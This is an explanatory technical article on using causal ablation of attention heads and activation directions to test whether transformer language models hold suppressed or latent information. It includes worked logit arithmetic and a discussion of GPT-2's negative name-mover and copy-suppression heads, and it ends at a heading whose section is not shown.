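# Causal ablation as a test for suppressed or latent information in language models

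## What does it mean for a model to hold information it does not express?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a score to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It computes these scores through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results, called activations, often contain information that the scores don't show. Causal ablation tests whether a particular part of the model is responsible for this difference. A researcher removes or weakens that part, runs the model again on the same text and compares the scores. If a fact or a social stereotype appears in the scores after the change, the part may have been suppressing it. Determining whether it was requires a fairly exact idea of what it means for a system made of vectors and sums to contain information without expressing it.

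### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token. The components of the model then add to this vector layer by layer. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms what is already there; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, note that MLP layers often retrieve factual knowledge. No component overwrites the vector. Each computes something from the current stream and adds the result, so that after $L$ layers the stream is a plain sum:

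$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ the summed output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ the output of its MLP layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) developed this view of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and showed that the heads within a layer act independently. They also noted that whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component deletes it.

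In the last step, the model multiplies the final vector $h_L$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, $z = W_U h_L$, contains one score per token, called a logit. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the final vector has 1,600 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. For two tokens A and B with $\Delta = z_A - z_B$, A's share of their combined probability is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$.

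Since the unembedding is linear, the logit difference is a sum of contributions, just as the stream is. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the rows of $W_U$ for the two tokens, a component with output $c$ contributes exactly $(w_A - w_B)\cdot c$. Adding the embedding's contribution to those of the components gives $\Delta$. Real models also rescale the stream before the unembedding (normalisation), which makes each contribution depend on the overall length of the stream vector. The examples below ignore this rescaling.

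### Directions, probes and lenses

A direction is a unit vector $\phi$ in the space of activations, and the coordinate of an activation $h$ along it is the dot product $\phi \cdot h$. If that coordinate is high for sentences about women and low for sentences about men, the direction tracks gender. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis that properties correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which models encode properties nonlinearly.

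A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where training sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into class probabilities. High accuracy on fresh examples means that the property is decodable from the activation. The weights of a two-class linear probe, scaled to unit length, are themselves a direction, and many of the directions that researchers later ablate come from probes.

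The logit lens needs no training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in the blog post *interpreting GPT*, by applying the model's last step to a layer $\ell$ in the middle of the network:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

The logit lens decodes a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if computation stopped there. In GPT-2, these predictions often came close to the final one well before the last layer. The method assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which isn't always true. Nostalgebraist also warned from the start that activations probably contain information that no list of token scores would show.

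Gurnee and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem of coordinates in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens starts from the matrix of partial derivatives that describes how a small nudge to an activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$. They averaged this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

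$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The lens outputs a ranked list of the tokens that an activation, on average across contexts, makes the model more likely to produce now or later. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction tied to one token, and researchers have since ablated some of these directions to look for states that a model does not express. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains mathematically when the averaged matrix is close to the best possible linear readout, and attributes the matrix's errors to nonlinear computation and non-Gaussian activations.

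### Latent information

Latent information is information that someone can read from the activations with such tools but that the output does not show. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives a computable definition for facts. For a given question, it pairs each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and counts the fraction of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. External scoring methods may use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method scores clearly higher on this measure than every external method.

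The study used a linear classifier as the internal method and tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

Requiring the internal method to beat every external one guards against mistaking information already available in the output for hidden knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises and answered "yes" every time, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. Someone who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the model couldn't tell the difference, and would then have taken a successful probe as evidence of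 hidden knowledge. Yet the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, without any probe, separated valid from invalid conclusions with a ranking score of 0.887. The information had reached the output but never moved the logit difference far enough to change the answer.

### Absent, unused, outweighed, counteracted

Suppose that a model's output gives no sign of some property. From outside, four quite different situations look the same.

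The information may be absent, meaning that nothing in the activations distinguishes inputs that have the property from inputs that lack it. In that case, ablation cannot release the information, and any change in the output after an ablation has another cause.

The information may be present but unused. In that case, the activations distinguish the inputs along directions that neither the later components nor the unembedding respond to. Information left over from earlier processing can persist this way because the residual stream keeps whatever later components don't remove.

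The information may raise the logit of the right answer but be outweighed by a competing signal. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied factual questions on which the right answer is decodable from the middle layers while the model ranks another token first. They describe the outcome by the margin, which is the right answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival. Part of a rival's lead can come from a baseline unrelated to the question, since frequent tokens tend to start with higher logits. When they raised the support for the right answer to the level typical of the model's own successes, it ranked first in the majority of failures in most of the models. Weak support is therefore enough to describe such errors without assuming that any component blocks the answer, although Ruscio and Thompson add that an edit to the final vector does not identify the cause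 further upstream.

Information may also be present but actively counteracted, when a component detects the signal and, in response, adds an output that opposes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that read information and write out its negative, and suggested that they clear space in a crowded residual stream. A component that erases an intermediate result the model no longer needs is cancelling information, but that information would not have changed the answer. Strictly speaking, a component suppresses information only if the information would otherwise have changed the output.

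The distinction between suppressed and unused information is useful to auditors because a mechanism that suppresses a stereotype might fail on other inputs, while a stereotype that is present but unused may never matter.

### Why a probe cannot separate them

A probe tests whether a property can be decoded at a given place in the model. Its accuracy can be equally high whether later components leave the information unused, outweigh it or cancel it. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) examined the habit of inferring more than decodability from high accuracy, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) repeats the point that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model causally uses it.

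Unused, outweighed and counteracted information are easy to confuse. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on trials where the model had answered wrongly, a probe on the final layer found the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the chance level. The paper treats this as evidence for the hypothesis that the information was "present but not used". The accuracy alone is equally consistent with an outweighed answer, because a correct token ranked second would leave the same sort of trace. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) classifies a model's answers to yes/no questions about cause and effect by whether the internal signal is right and whether the stated answer is right. The category that gives the paper its name, a right signal with a wrong answer, does not distinguish between unused, outweighed and counteracted information.

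A probe's accuracy is an imperfect guide to whether a model holds a piece of information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a failed probe is poor evidence of absence. A linear probe, for example, will miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly. A successful probe can also mislead. According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe for grammatical category may rely on recognizing particular words rather than on detecting the category itself. The usual check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how accurate it still is.

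Decoding information from a direction in a model's activations also does not show whether that direction helps or harms performance. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a small model at a stage of training where it scored below chance on a forced-choice task. One direction in its activations separated repeated names from names that appeared once, and it seemed a likely cause of the low score. Subtracting half, one, two and four times this direction lowered accuracy further, from 0.317 to 0.297, 0.290, 0.270 and 0.230 respectively.

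Neither the logit lens nor the Jacobian lens shows whether a model uses a particular signal. The logit lens translates an activation into tokens without testing whether the activation affects the output. The Jacobian lens is closer to a causal measure because it is built from derivatives, but it gives the average effect over a thousand prompts, not the signal's effect in the text being studied.

### A worked example

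After the sentence opening "Maria put down the phone because", a model could continue with "she" or "he". Suppose that the early components together add 3.0 to the logit difference in favour of "she", and that one late attention head subtracts 2.8. The difference at the output is then 0.2, so by the formula above, "she" gets 55% of the probability that the two pronouns share. If the late head is removed, the difference becomes 3.0 and "she" gets 95%.

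This ablation proves something definite. On this sentence the late head is what keeps the two pronouns nearly level, and the rest of the model, left to itself, favours "she" strongly. It does not prove that the head was suppressing information about Maria's gender. At least three mechanisms would produce the same numbers, and they come apart only when the name changes to Mario:

| Mechanism | Early components, "Mario" | Late head, "Mario" | Logit difference | Share of "she" |
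|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head counteracts whatever gender signal it receives | −3.0 | +2.8 | −0.2 | 45% |
| The head favours "he" in every sentence | −3.0 | −2.8 | −5.8 | 0.3% |
| The early components favour "she" in every sentence | +3.0 | −2.8 | +0.2 | 55% |

Only the first row shows suppression. In the second row, a fixed preference outweighs the gender information in Maria's sentence, much as in the model that always answered "yes", but comparing the logits for the two sentences plainly reveals the gender information. In the third row, the jump from 55% to 95% has nothing to do with gender, since the early components have the same effect for Mario as for Maria.

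The 95% is a share of the combined probability of only two tokens, and both could be very unlikely compared with the rest of the vocabulary. The logit difference can also widen without "she" becoming more probable, for example when both logits fall and the logit for "he" falls further. The arithmetic is this simple only if the components after the head do not react to its removal and the researcher's replacement for it is neutral between the two pronouns.

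## How is a head or a direction removed or dampened?

To ablate a head, a researcher replaces its output with something else, and the choice of replacement can matter as much as the choice of head. In the sentence about Maria, deleting the late head raised the share of "she" from 55% to 95%. Other common ways of removing or dampening the same head could give 62% or 83%.

### Replacing a head's output

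At token position $t$, an attention head $h$ first computes a short vector $z_{h,t}$. The head's own slice of the layer's output matrix, $W_O^h$, then maps this vector into the residual stream, so for an input $x$ the head contributes

$$c_{h,t}(x) = W_O^h\, z_{h,t}(x)$$

Zero ablation replaces this contribution with $\tilde c_{h,t} = 0$. It tests how the model behaves with the head switched off entirely.

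An edit meant to remove a single head has to come before the output matrix, which spreads each head's output across all channels of the residual stream. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice after that multiplication and so removed a mixture of all the heads' outputs. In GPT-2 small, the effects this program assigned to the 144 heads had almost no correlation with those from the correct method (r = 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

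Mean ablation replaces the contribution with its average over a reference set of prompts $D$:

$$\tilde c_{h,t} = \mu_{h,t} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\,[c_{h,t}(x')]$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in models trained to reason, explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into a constant $\mu$ and an input-dependent deviation $\delta$, so that $c_{h,t}(x) = \mu_{h,t} + \delta_{h,t}(x)$. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Mean ablation therefore tests how much the model's output depends on the head's response to the particular input.

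Suppose the late head, which subtracts 2.8 from the logit difference in Maria's sentence, subtracts 2.5 on average over the reference prompts. Mean ablation then leaves a difference of 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5, and "she" gets 62%. Of the 2.8 that zero ablation adds, 2.5 comes from removing a constant offset and 0.3 from removing the head's response to Maria's sentence. Someone who ran only the zero ablation might conclude that the head suppresses Maria's gender, when most of its effect is a general bias towards "he".

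This conclusion depends on the reference set. A head that counteracts whatever gender signal it receives subtracts 2.8 for Maria and adds 2.8 for Mario. If the reference set has equal numbers of both sentences, the mean is zero, and mean ablation gives the same 95% as zero ablation. If all the reference sentences are about women, the mean is −2.8, and mean ablation changes nothing even though the head is suppressing gender. The reference prompts must therefore vary in the property being tested, and should otherwise resemble the test prompt.

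Zero ablation and mean ablation give similar results in some experiments. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed from Llama-3.1-8B the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, a gap within the variation between runs. The two methods can also differ greatly. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a first layer whose heads seemed to add little more than a constant. Mean ablation in that layer raised the model's squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, but the paper warns that zeroing such a head could do serious damage even though its output does not depend on the input.

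Mean ablation isn't always gentler or more informative than zero ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in image classifiers, setting units to their mean did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation lowered a mathematics score from about 60 to about 50 whether it was applied to five "reasoning heads" or to five comparison heads. The study's prompts varied so much in length and content that a well-matched reference set was hard to build, so it used zero ablation and treated large drops only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which calls zero an arbitrary value for the model, ran its main experiments with both methods, which is safer.

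Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt drawn at random, $\tilde c_{h,t} = c_{h,t}(x')$. The replacement is always a real output of the head, and the experiment tests whether it matters that the head processed this input rather than another. Since the result varies from draw to draw, researchers average over many draws. Suppose the late head subtracts 1.0 on half the reference prompts and 4.0 on the other half. Resampling then gives a logit difference of 2.0 or −1.0. The average is 0.5, the same as under mean ablation, but the average share of "she" is 57%, compared with 62% under mean ablation, because probabilities are not linear in logits.

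In counterfactual ablation, the researcher chooses the other prompt so that it differs only in the property of interest, for example by changing Maria to Mario. The swap removes the original information and inserts the opposite. A head that counteracts gender would then add 2.8 in Maria's sentence instead of subtracting it, bringing the difference to 5.8. If the head subtracts 2.8 in every sentence, the swap would leave the output unchanged. Zero ablation gives 3.0 for both heads, so it does not distinguish them.

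Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes the information that the component carried, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the component with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average:

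$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\ \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the original model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of the discrepancy. The equation has no closed-form solution, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They tested the method on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. They attribute all of the additional loss under the other three methods to spoofing.

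Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that best preserves the model's original outputs, which makes it a cautious test of suppression. If a stereotype appears anyway, a badly chosen replacement is unlikely to be the cause. This advantage depends on what the constant is fitted to. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits it to the language-modelling loss on the task's own data. A constant fitted to correct answers could push the model towards them, which would spoil a test for suppressed knowledge.

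### Weakening a head and restricting its attention

Dampening multiplies the head's contribution by a factor between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde c_{h,t} = \alpha\, c_{h,t}(x)$$

Dampening tests how the output changes with the strength of the head. Halving the late head's output gives a logit difference of 3.0 − 1.4 = 1.6, or 83% for "she". If nothing after the head reacts, the logit difference follows the straight line $3.0 - 2.8\alpha$, so a curve in a real model suggests that later components or the normalisation are responding. Dampening shrinks the head's constant offset along with its response to the prompt. To weaken only the response, a researcher can use $\mu_{h,t} + \alpha\,(c_{h,t}(x) - \mu_{h,t})$, which for $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a logit difference of 0.35, or 59% for "she".

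Scaling a head's weights is not the same as scaling its output. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) multiplied all four of a head's weight matrices by a very small number, which all but removes the head. The effect of a moderate factor would be hard to interpret. Ignoring bias terms, halving all four matrices cuts the output to a quarter, because the value and output matrices multiply each other. It also makes the head's attention more even, because the query and key matrices determine where the head attends.

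A more selective intervention leaves the head in place but stops it from reading certain tokens. A head computes its attention weights from query vectors $Q$ and key vectors $K$ of length $d_k$, and uses them to average the value vectors $V$ of the current and earlier positions. Blocking adds a mask $B$ to the scores:

$$z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B\right)V$$

The mask is $-\infty$ for each blocked pair of positions and 0 elsewhere. The softmax turns $-\infty$ into a weight of zero and shares the lost weight among the remaining positions. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax would cut the same link without increasing the others. Blocking a pair tests whether the head depends on attending to a given token directly. If the late head stops opposing "she" once it can no longer attend to "Maria", its opposition depended on that link. If nothing changes, the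 head may still get the gender from a later token, where an earlier head copied it.

Removing a head can also change where later heads attend. To measure the effect of ablation without this change, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, first run the model without ablation and record all its attention weights. They then run it again with the head ablated and make every other head use the recorded weights. Later heads still attend to the same tokens, but the content they copy can change. The results were similar to those of full ablation, which suggests that changes in attention contributed little.

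### Removing a direction

A head may do several jobs, and a property may be spread over several heads. Directional ablation instead targets one coordinate of an activation $h$, whichever components contributed to it. For a unit vector $v$,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The new activation has a coordinate of zero along $v$ and is unchanged in every perpendicular direction. The operation tests whether later computation depends on this coordinate. When the researcher applies it to the final vector, and again ignoring normalisation, the logit difference changes by exactly

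$$-(h \cdot v)\,(w_A - w_B)\cdot v$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the unembedding rows of the two tokens. If $v$ is perpendicular to $w_A - w_B$, a probe could read gender from it perfectly and removing it would still leave the pronouns' logit difference as it was. At an earlier layer, the edit also affects the components that follow, and these may add to the same direction again. Keeping the coordinate at zero therefore requires repeating the subtraction after every later layer.

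Zero is no more natural a value for a coordinate than for a head. Suppose that a gender coordinate is about 3 for sentences about men and 5 for sentences about women. Setting it to 0 gives a value that the model never produces for either. Setting it to its mean, $\mu_v = 4$, removes the difference without leaving the usual range:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v - \mu_v)\,v$$

Mean ablation tests whether the output depends on how the coordinate varies between inputs, whereas zero ablation also removes the effect of the coordinate's typical value.

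The same subtraction works for several directions at once and inside a single head. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, took up to 400 pairs of sentences that differed only in the gender of the pronouns and recorded how each selected head's output shifted between the two versions. A singular value decomposition of these shifts gave the four directions in which the output changed most. With these directions as the rows of a matrix $V_h$, the edited output of the head is

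$$x_h' = x_h - V_h^\top V_h\, x_h$$

Editing only the gender subspace of a head's output tests whether the part that varies with gender accounts for the head's effect on the model's output. In GPT-2, Jahan edited 20 of the 144 heads with this subspace method and compared the result with zeroing 20 heads entirely. The average difference in probability between paired pronouns fell from 15.3 to 9.8 percentage points with the subspace method and to 10.5 with zeroing. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 71 to 76 with the subspace method and to 96 with zeroing. Since the two methods had similar effects on pronouns, most of the extra damage from zeroing came from losing parts of the heads' output outside the gender subspace.

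A single direction seldom holds all the information about a property. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that newly trained probes could usually still read the property after one direction was removed. In iterative nullspace projection, the researcher trains a probe, removes its directions, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. The final edit is $h' = h - V^\top V h$, where the rows of $V$ are all the directions removed. This edit tests whether the model can still do its task without any linearly readable trace of the property at that layer. Jiang allowed up to 100 directions in models whose activations had only 128 dimensions. Removing that many directions harms the model even when they are arbitrary, so Jiang compared each result with the removal of a random subspace of the same size.

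LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) reaches the same goal in one step. If a property has two values, and $d$ is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, the edit is

$$h' = h - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\; d$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the activations. After this edit the two groups have the same average, and a linear probe trained on the result with a standard convex loss does no better than one that ignores the activation. Among the edits that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change. It therefore tests dependence on linearly readable information at a lower cost to everything else in the activation. Neither method guarantees the removal of information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

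### Direct effects, total effects and single routes

An ablation can change the output in two ways. The component no longer adds its own vector to the stream, and every later component receives a different input. If $\tilde c$ replaces $c$, the direct effect on the logit difference is

$$\text{direct} = (w_A - w_B)\cdot(\tilde c - c)$$

and the total effect is the logit difference with the ablation in place minus the original one. What remains after subtracting the direct effect from the total is the indirect effect, which passes through later components. A researcher can compute the direct effect of zero ablation from the recorded activations of an ordinary run, but the total effect requires running the rest of the model again.

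Suppose an MLP layer follows the late head in Maria's sentence, and zeroing the head makes this layer push towards "he" by 0.9. The direct effect is +2.8, the indirect effect is −0.9 and the total effect is +1.9. The final difference is 2.1, so "she" gets 89% instead of the 95% it would get without the indirect effect. The total effect shows how the model would behave without the head, whose own contribution is the direct effect. Later components may also add to a head's effect, so a head with almost no direct effect can still matter a lot.

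Path patching measures the effect along one chosen route. Yang and colleagues used it on a task in which a model reads about someone turning around in a room and has to predict which object comes into view. They paired each prompt with a corrupted version in which the last turn went the other way. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the chosen head's output taken from the corrupted run, holding every component off the tested route at its original value.
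3. Measure how far the logits move.

The same method can test whether the late head in Maria's sentence acts through the MLP layer. The researcher replaces the head's output only in the input to that layer, records the layer's new output and inserts it into an otherwise unchanged run. If the logit difference falls by 0.9, this route accounts for the whole indirect effect. The replacement can come from a corrupted prompt or be a fixed value. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) cuts single connections by computing the receiving component as if the sender's output were zero or its average over the training set.

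Yang and colleagues report each effect as a fraction of the difference between the two prompts:

$$\varphi = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{original}}}{\Delta_{\text{corrupted}} - \Delta_{\text{original}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the route makes no difference, and 1 means that it accounts for the entire change. This scale works well for information that the output shows but badly for suppressed information, because suppression makes the outputs for the two prompts similar. For example, with a head that counteracts gender, the logit difference is 0.2 for Maria and −0.2 for Mario. Inserting the head's output for Mario into Maria's sentence raises the logit difference for Maria to 5.8, so $\varphi = 5.6/(-0.4) = -14$. The raw change of 5.6 is much easier to interpret.

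### One token position or all of them

A head produces an output at every token, and a researcher can ablate it at one position or throughout the text. Ablating the late head only at "because", where the model predicts the pronoun, tests what it contributes at that step. Ablating it everywhere also removes its outputs at "Maria" and the other earlier tokens, and heads in later layers might have copied those outputs forward. If the head is in the last layer, both choices give the same scores for the next token, since there are no later heads to copy from the earlier positions.

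The choice of which positions to ablate also depends on the measurement. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaced heads' outputs with their means at all positions because it measured prediction error on every token of 10,000 documents. An ablation meant to change a generated answer has to stay in place for each new token. Mean ablation at a particular position works best with an average taken at the same position in similar prompts, because if the tenth token is a name in one prompt and a verb in another, the average corresponds to neither.

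### Choosing what to measure

The logit difference is the usual measure when the question concerns two specific answers. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, tracked the difference between the correct and incorrect options while zeroing more and more heads. The difference does not show which of the two logits moved. Suppose that over the whole vocabulary "she" starts with a probability of 11% and "he" with 9%. Removing the late head could widen their logit difference from 0.2 to 3.0 either by raising the logit of "she" or by lowering that of "he":

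| | Logit difference | Probability of "she" | Probability of "he" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 0.2 | 11% | 9% | 0 |
| Logit of "she" rises by 2.8 | 3.0 | 67% | 3% | 0.68 |
| Logit of "he" falls by 2.8 | 3.0 | 12% | 0.6% | 0.16 |

The ablation makes a hidden preference for "she" visible in what the model is likely to write only when the logit of "she" rises. If the logit of "he" falls instead, the head had been promoting "he", and removing it does little to make "she" more likely.

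The absolute logits distinguish these cases, but they also include shifts common to all tokens. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary removes those shifts. Probabilities are closer to the model's behaviour, but the same change in logits moves them less near 0% and 100%. Halving the late head raises the probability of "she" by 28 percentage points, from 55% to 83%, while removing the other half raises it by only 12 more, to 95%, although each step changes the logit difference by 1.4.

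The KL divergence compares the whole distribution before the ablation, $p$, with the one after it, $p'$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_v p_v \ln \frac{p_v}{p'_v}$$

It detects changes the researcher did not think to look for, including damage unrelated to gender. Because it is never negative, it does not show whether the model moved towards or away from a stereotype.

Accuracy and generated text are the coarsest measures, because the output changes only when a different token becomes the most likely. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy further. It scored 99.5% on a copying task, where a head could make the model much less confident without changing any of its answers. The log-probability of the correct answer still varied in both cases.

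Generated text shows whether an effect is large enough to matter to a user. In the model that Yang and colleagues studied most closely, one late head attended strongly to the word "unknown", the required answer when the text does not settle which object is in view. Ablating this head lowered the share of "unknown" answers from 65.78% to 40.73%. This clearly changed the model's behaviour, but the model could have been replacing "unknown" with correct objects or with guesses. To tell which, researchers would need to score the new answers and, ideally, compare the correct object's logit before and after the ablation.

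## Which attention heads push tokens down, and why?

While tracing how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found two attention heads that consistently lowered the correct name's score. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". Li and Janson later used the same kind of sentence. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

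### Negative heads

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues applied path patching to the direct route from each head to the logits, taking the replacement outputs from matching sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell for three heads, the name movers, which attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. It rose for two others, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) and head 10 in layer 11 (L11H10), so these heads had been reducing the correct name's lead in the ordinary run. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers.

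The weights of these two negative heads also show that they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues took the activation at a name's position after the first MLP layer, passed it through a negative head's value and output matrices with the sign reversed, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

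Another group of heads in the same model, the S-inhibition heads, counteracts the repeated name, "John", in a different way. They pass on information that makes the name movers attend less to "John", so less of it reaches the output.

It seems odd that training would produce heads that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that these negative heads help the model hedge, since the training loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The sentences about Mary and John could not confirm or rule this out, because the copied name is always correct in them.

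### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training text. They concluded that the head's main role has nothing to do with names. It has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
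3. The head adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more probable.

GPT-2 small continues the proverb as "love and love" when L10H7 is ablated, according to a blog post on the study by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing. The same mechanism accounts for the negative effect on "Mary". The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the head lowers its score, though not by enough to change the model's answer.

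McDougall and colleagues first checked this description against ordinary text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that L10H7 affected most. These predictions accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. In 80% of the sample, a single token met all three of the following conditions. The logit lens, applied just before the head, ranked it among the ten most likely continuations, it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and it was one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

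Next they asked whether the weights alone would predict this behaviour. The logits that the head adds when it attends to a single token are, apart from normalisation, a column of the matrix

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ holds the token embeddings, $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $\text{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP layer, whose output represents the head's input better than the raw embedding does. Each diagonal entry shows how attending to a token changes that token's own logit. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative of the 50,257 in its column. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

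A second matrix, $W_U\, W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices, shows where the head attends when the residual stream predicts a given token. In 95.72% of rows, the highest attention score went to an earlier copy of the predicted token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head could be matching similar vectors. To test this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with a token's ordinary representation in place of its prediction. The match was much weaker, which is evidence that the head responds to predictions.

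### What the 76.9% figure measures

The third test ablated everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. It kept the head's output only from the 5% of source tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, it kept only the part that lowered the logit of the attended token. If copy suppression were all the head did, this ablation would not change the model's predictions.

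McDougall and colleagues measured the change as a KL divergence from the original predictions, averaged over OpenWebText, and compared it with the change caused by mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}} = 0.769$$

$\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}$ is the average divergence under the copy-suppression-preserving ablation, and $\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}$ is the average under mean ablation. Keeping only copy suppression thus leaves 23.1% of the divergence that mean-ablating the head's direct effect causes. In the 1% of cases where mean ablation caused the most divergence, the score rose to 88.1%.

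The figure is based on KL divergence, so it doesn't measure the share of tokens on which the head suppresses copying or the share of the head's effect on the logits. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so an ablation that reproduced only half of every logit change would still score about 75%. KL divergence also gives most weight to tokens that were already probable, a weakness that McDougall and colleagues acknowledge in the blog post.

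The score also depends on letting the head attend where it normally does. When McDougall and colleagues restricted the head's query to the directions of predicted tokens, the ablation preserved less of its effect. L10H7 must therefore use some other information to decide where to attend. Copy suppression is well supported as a description of what the head writes, but the study does not fully explain when the head acts or how strongly.

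### The same heads on other tasks

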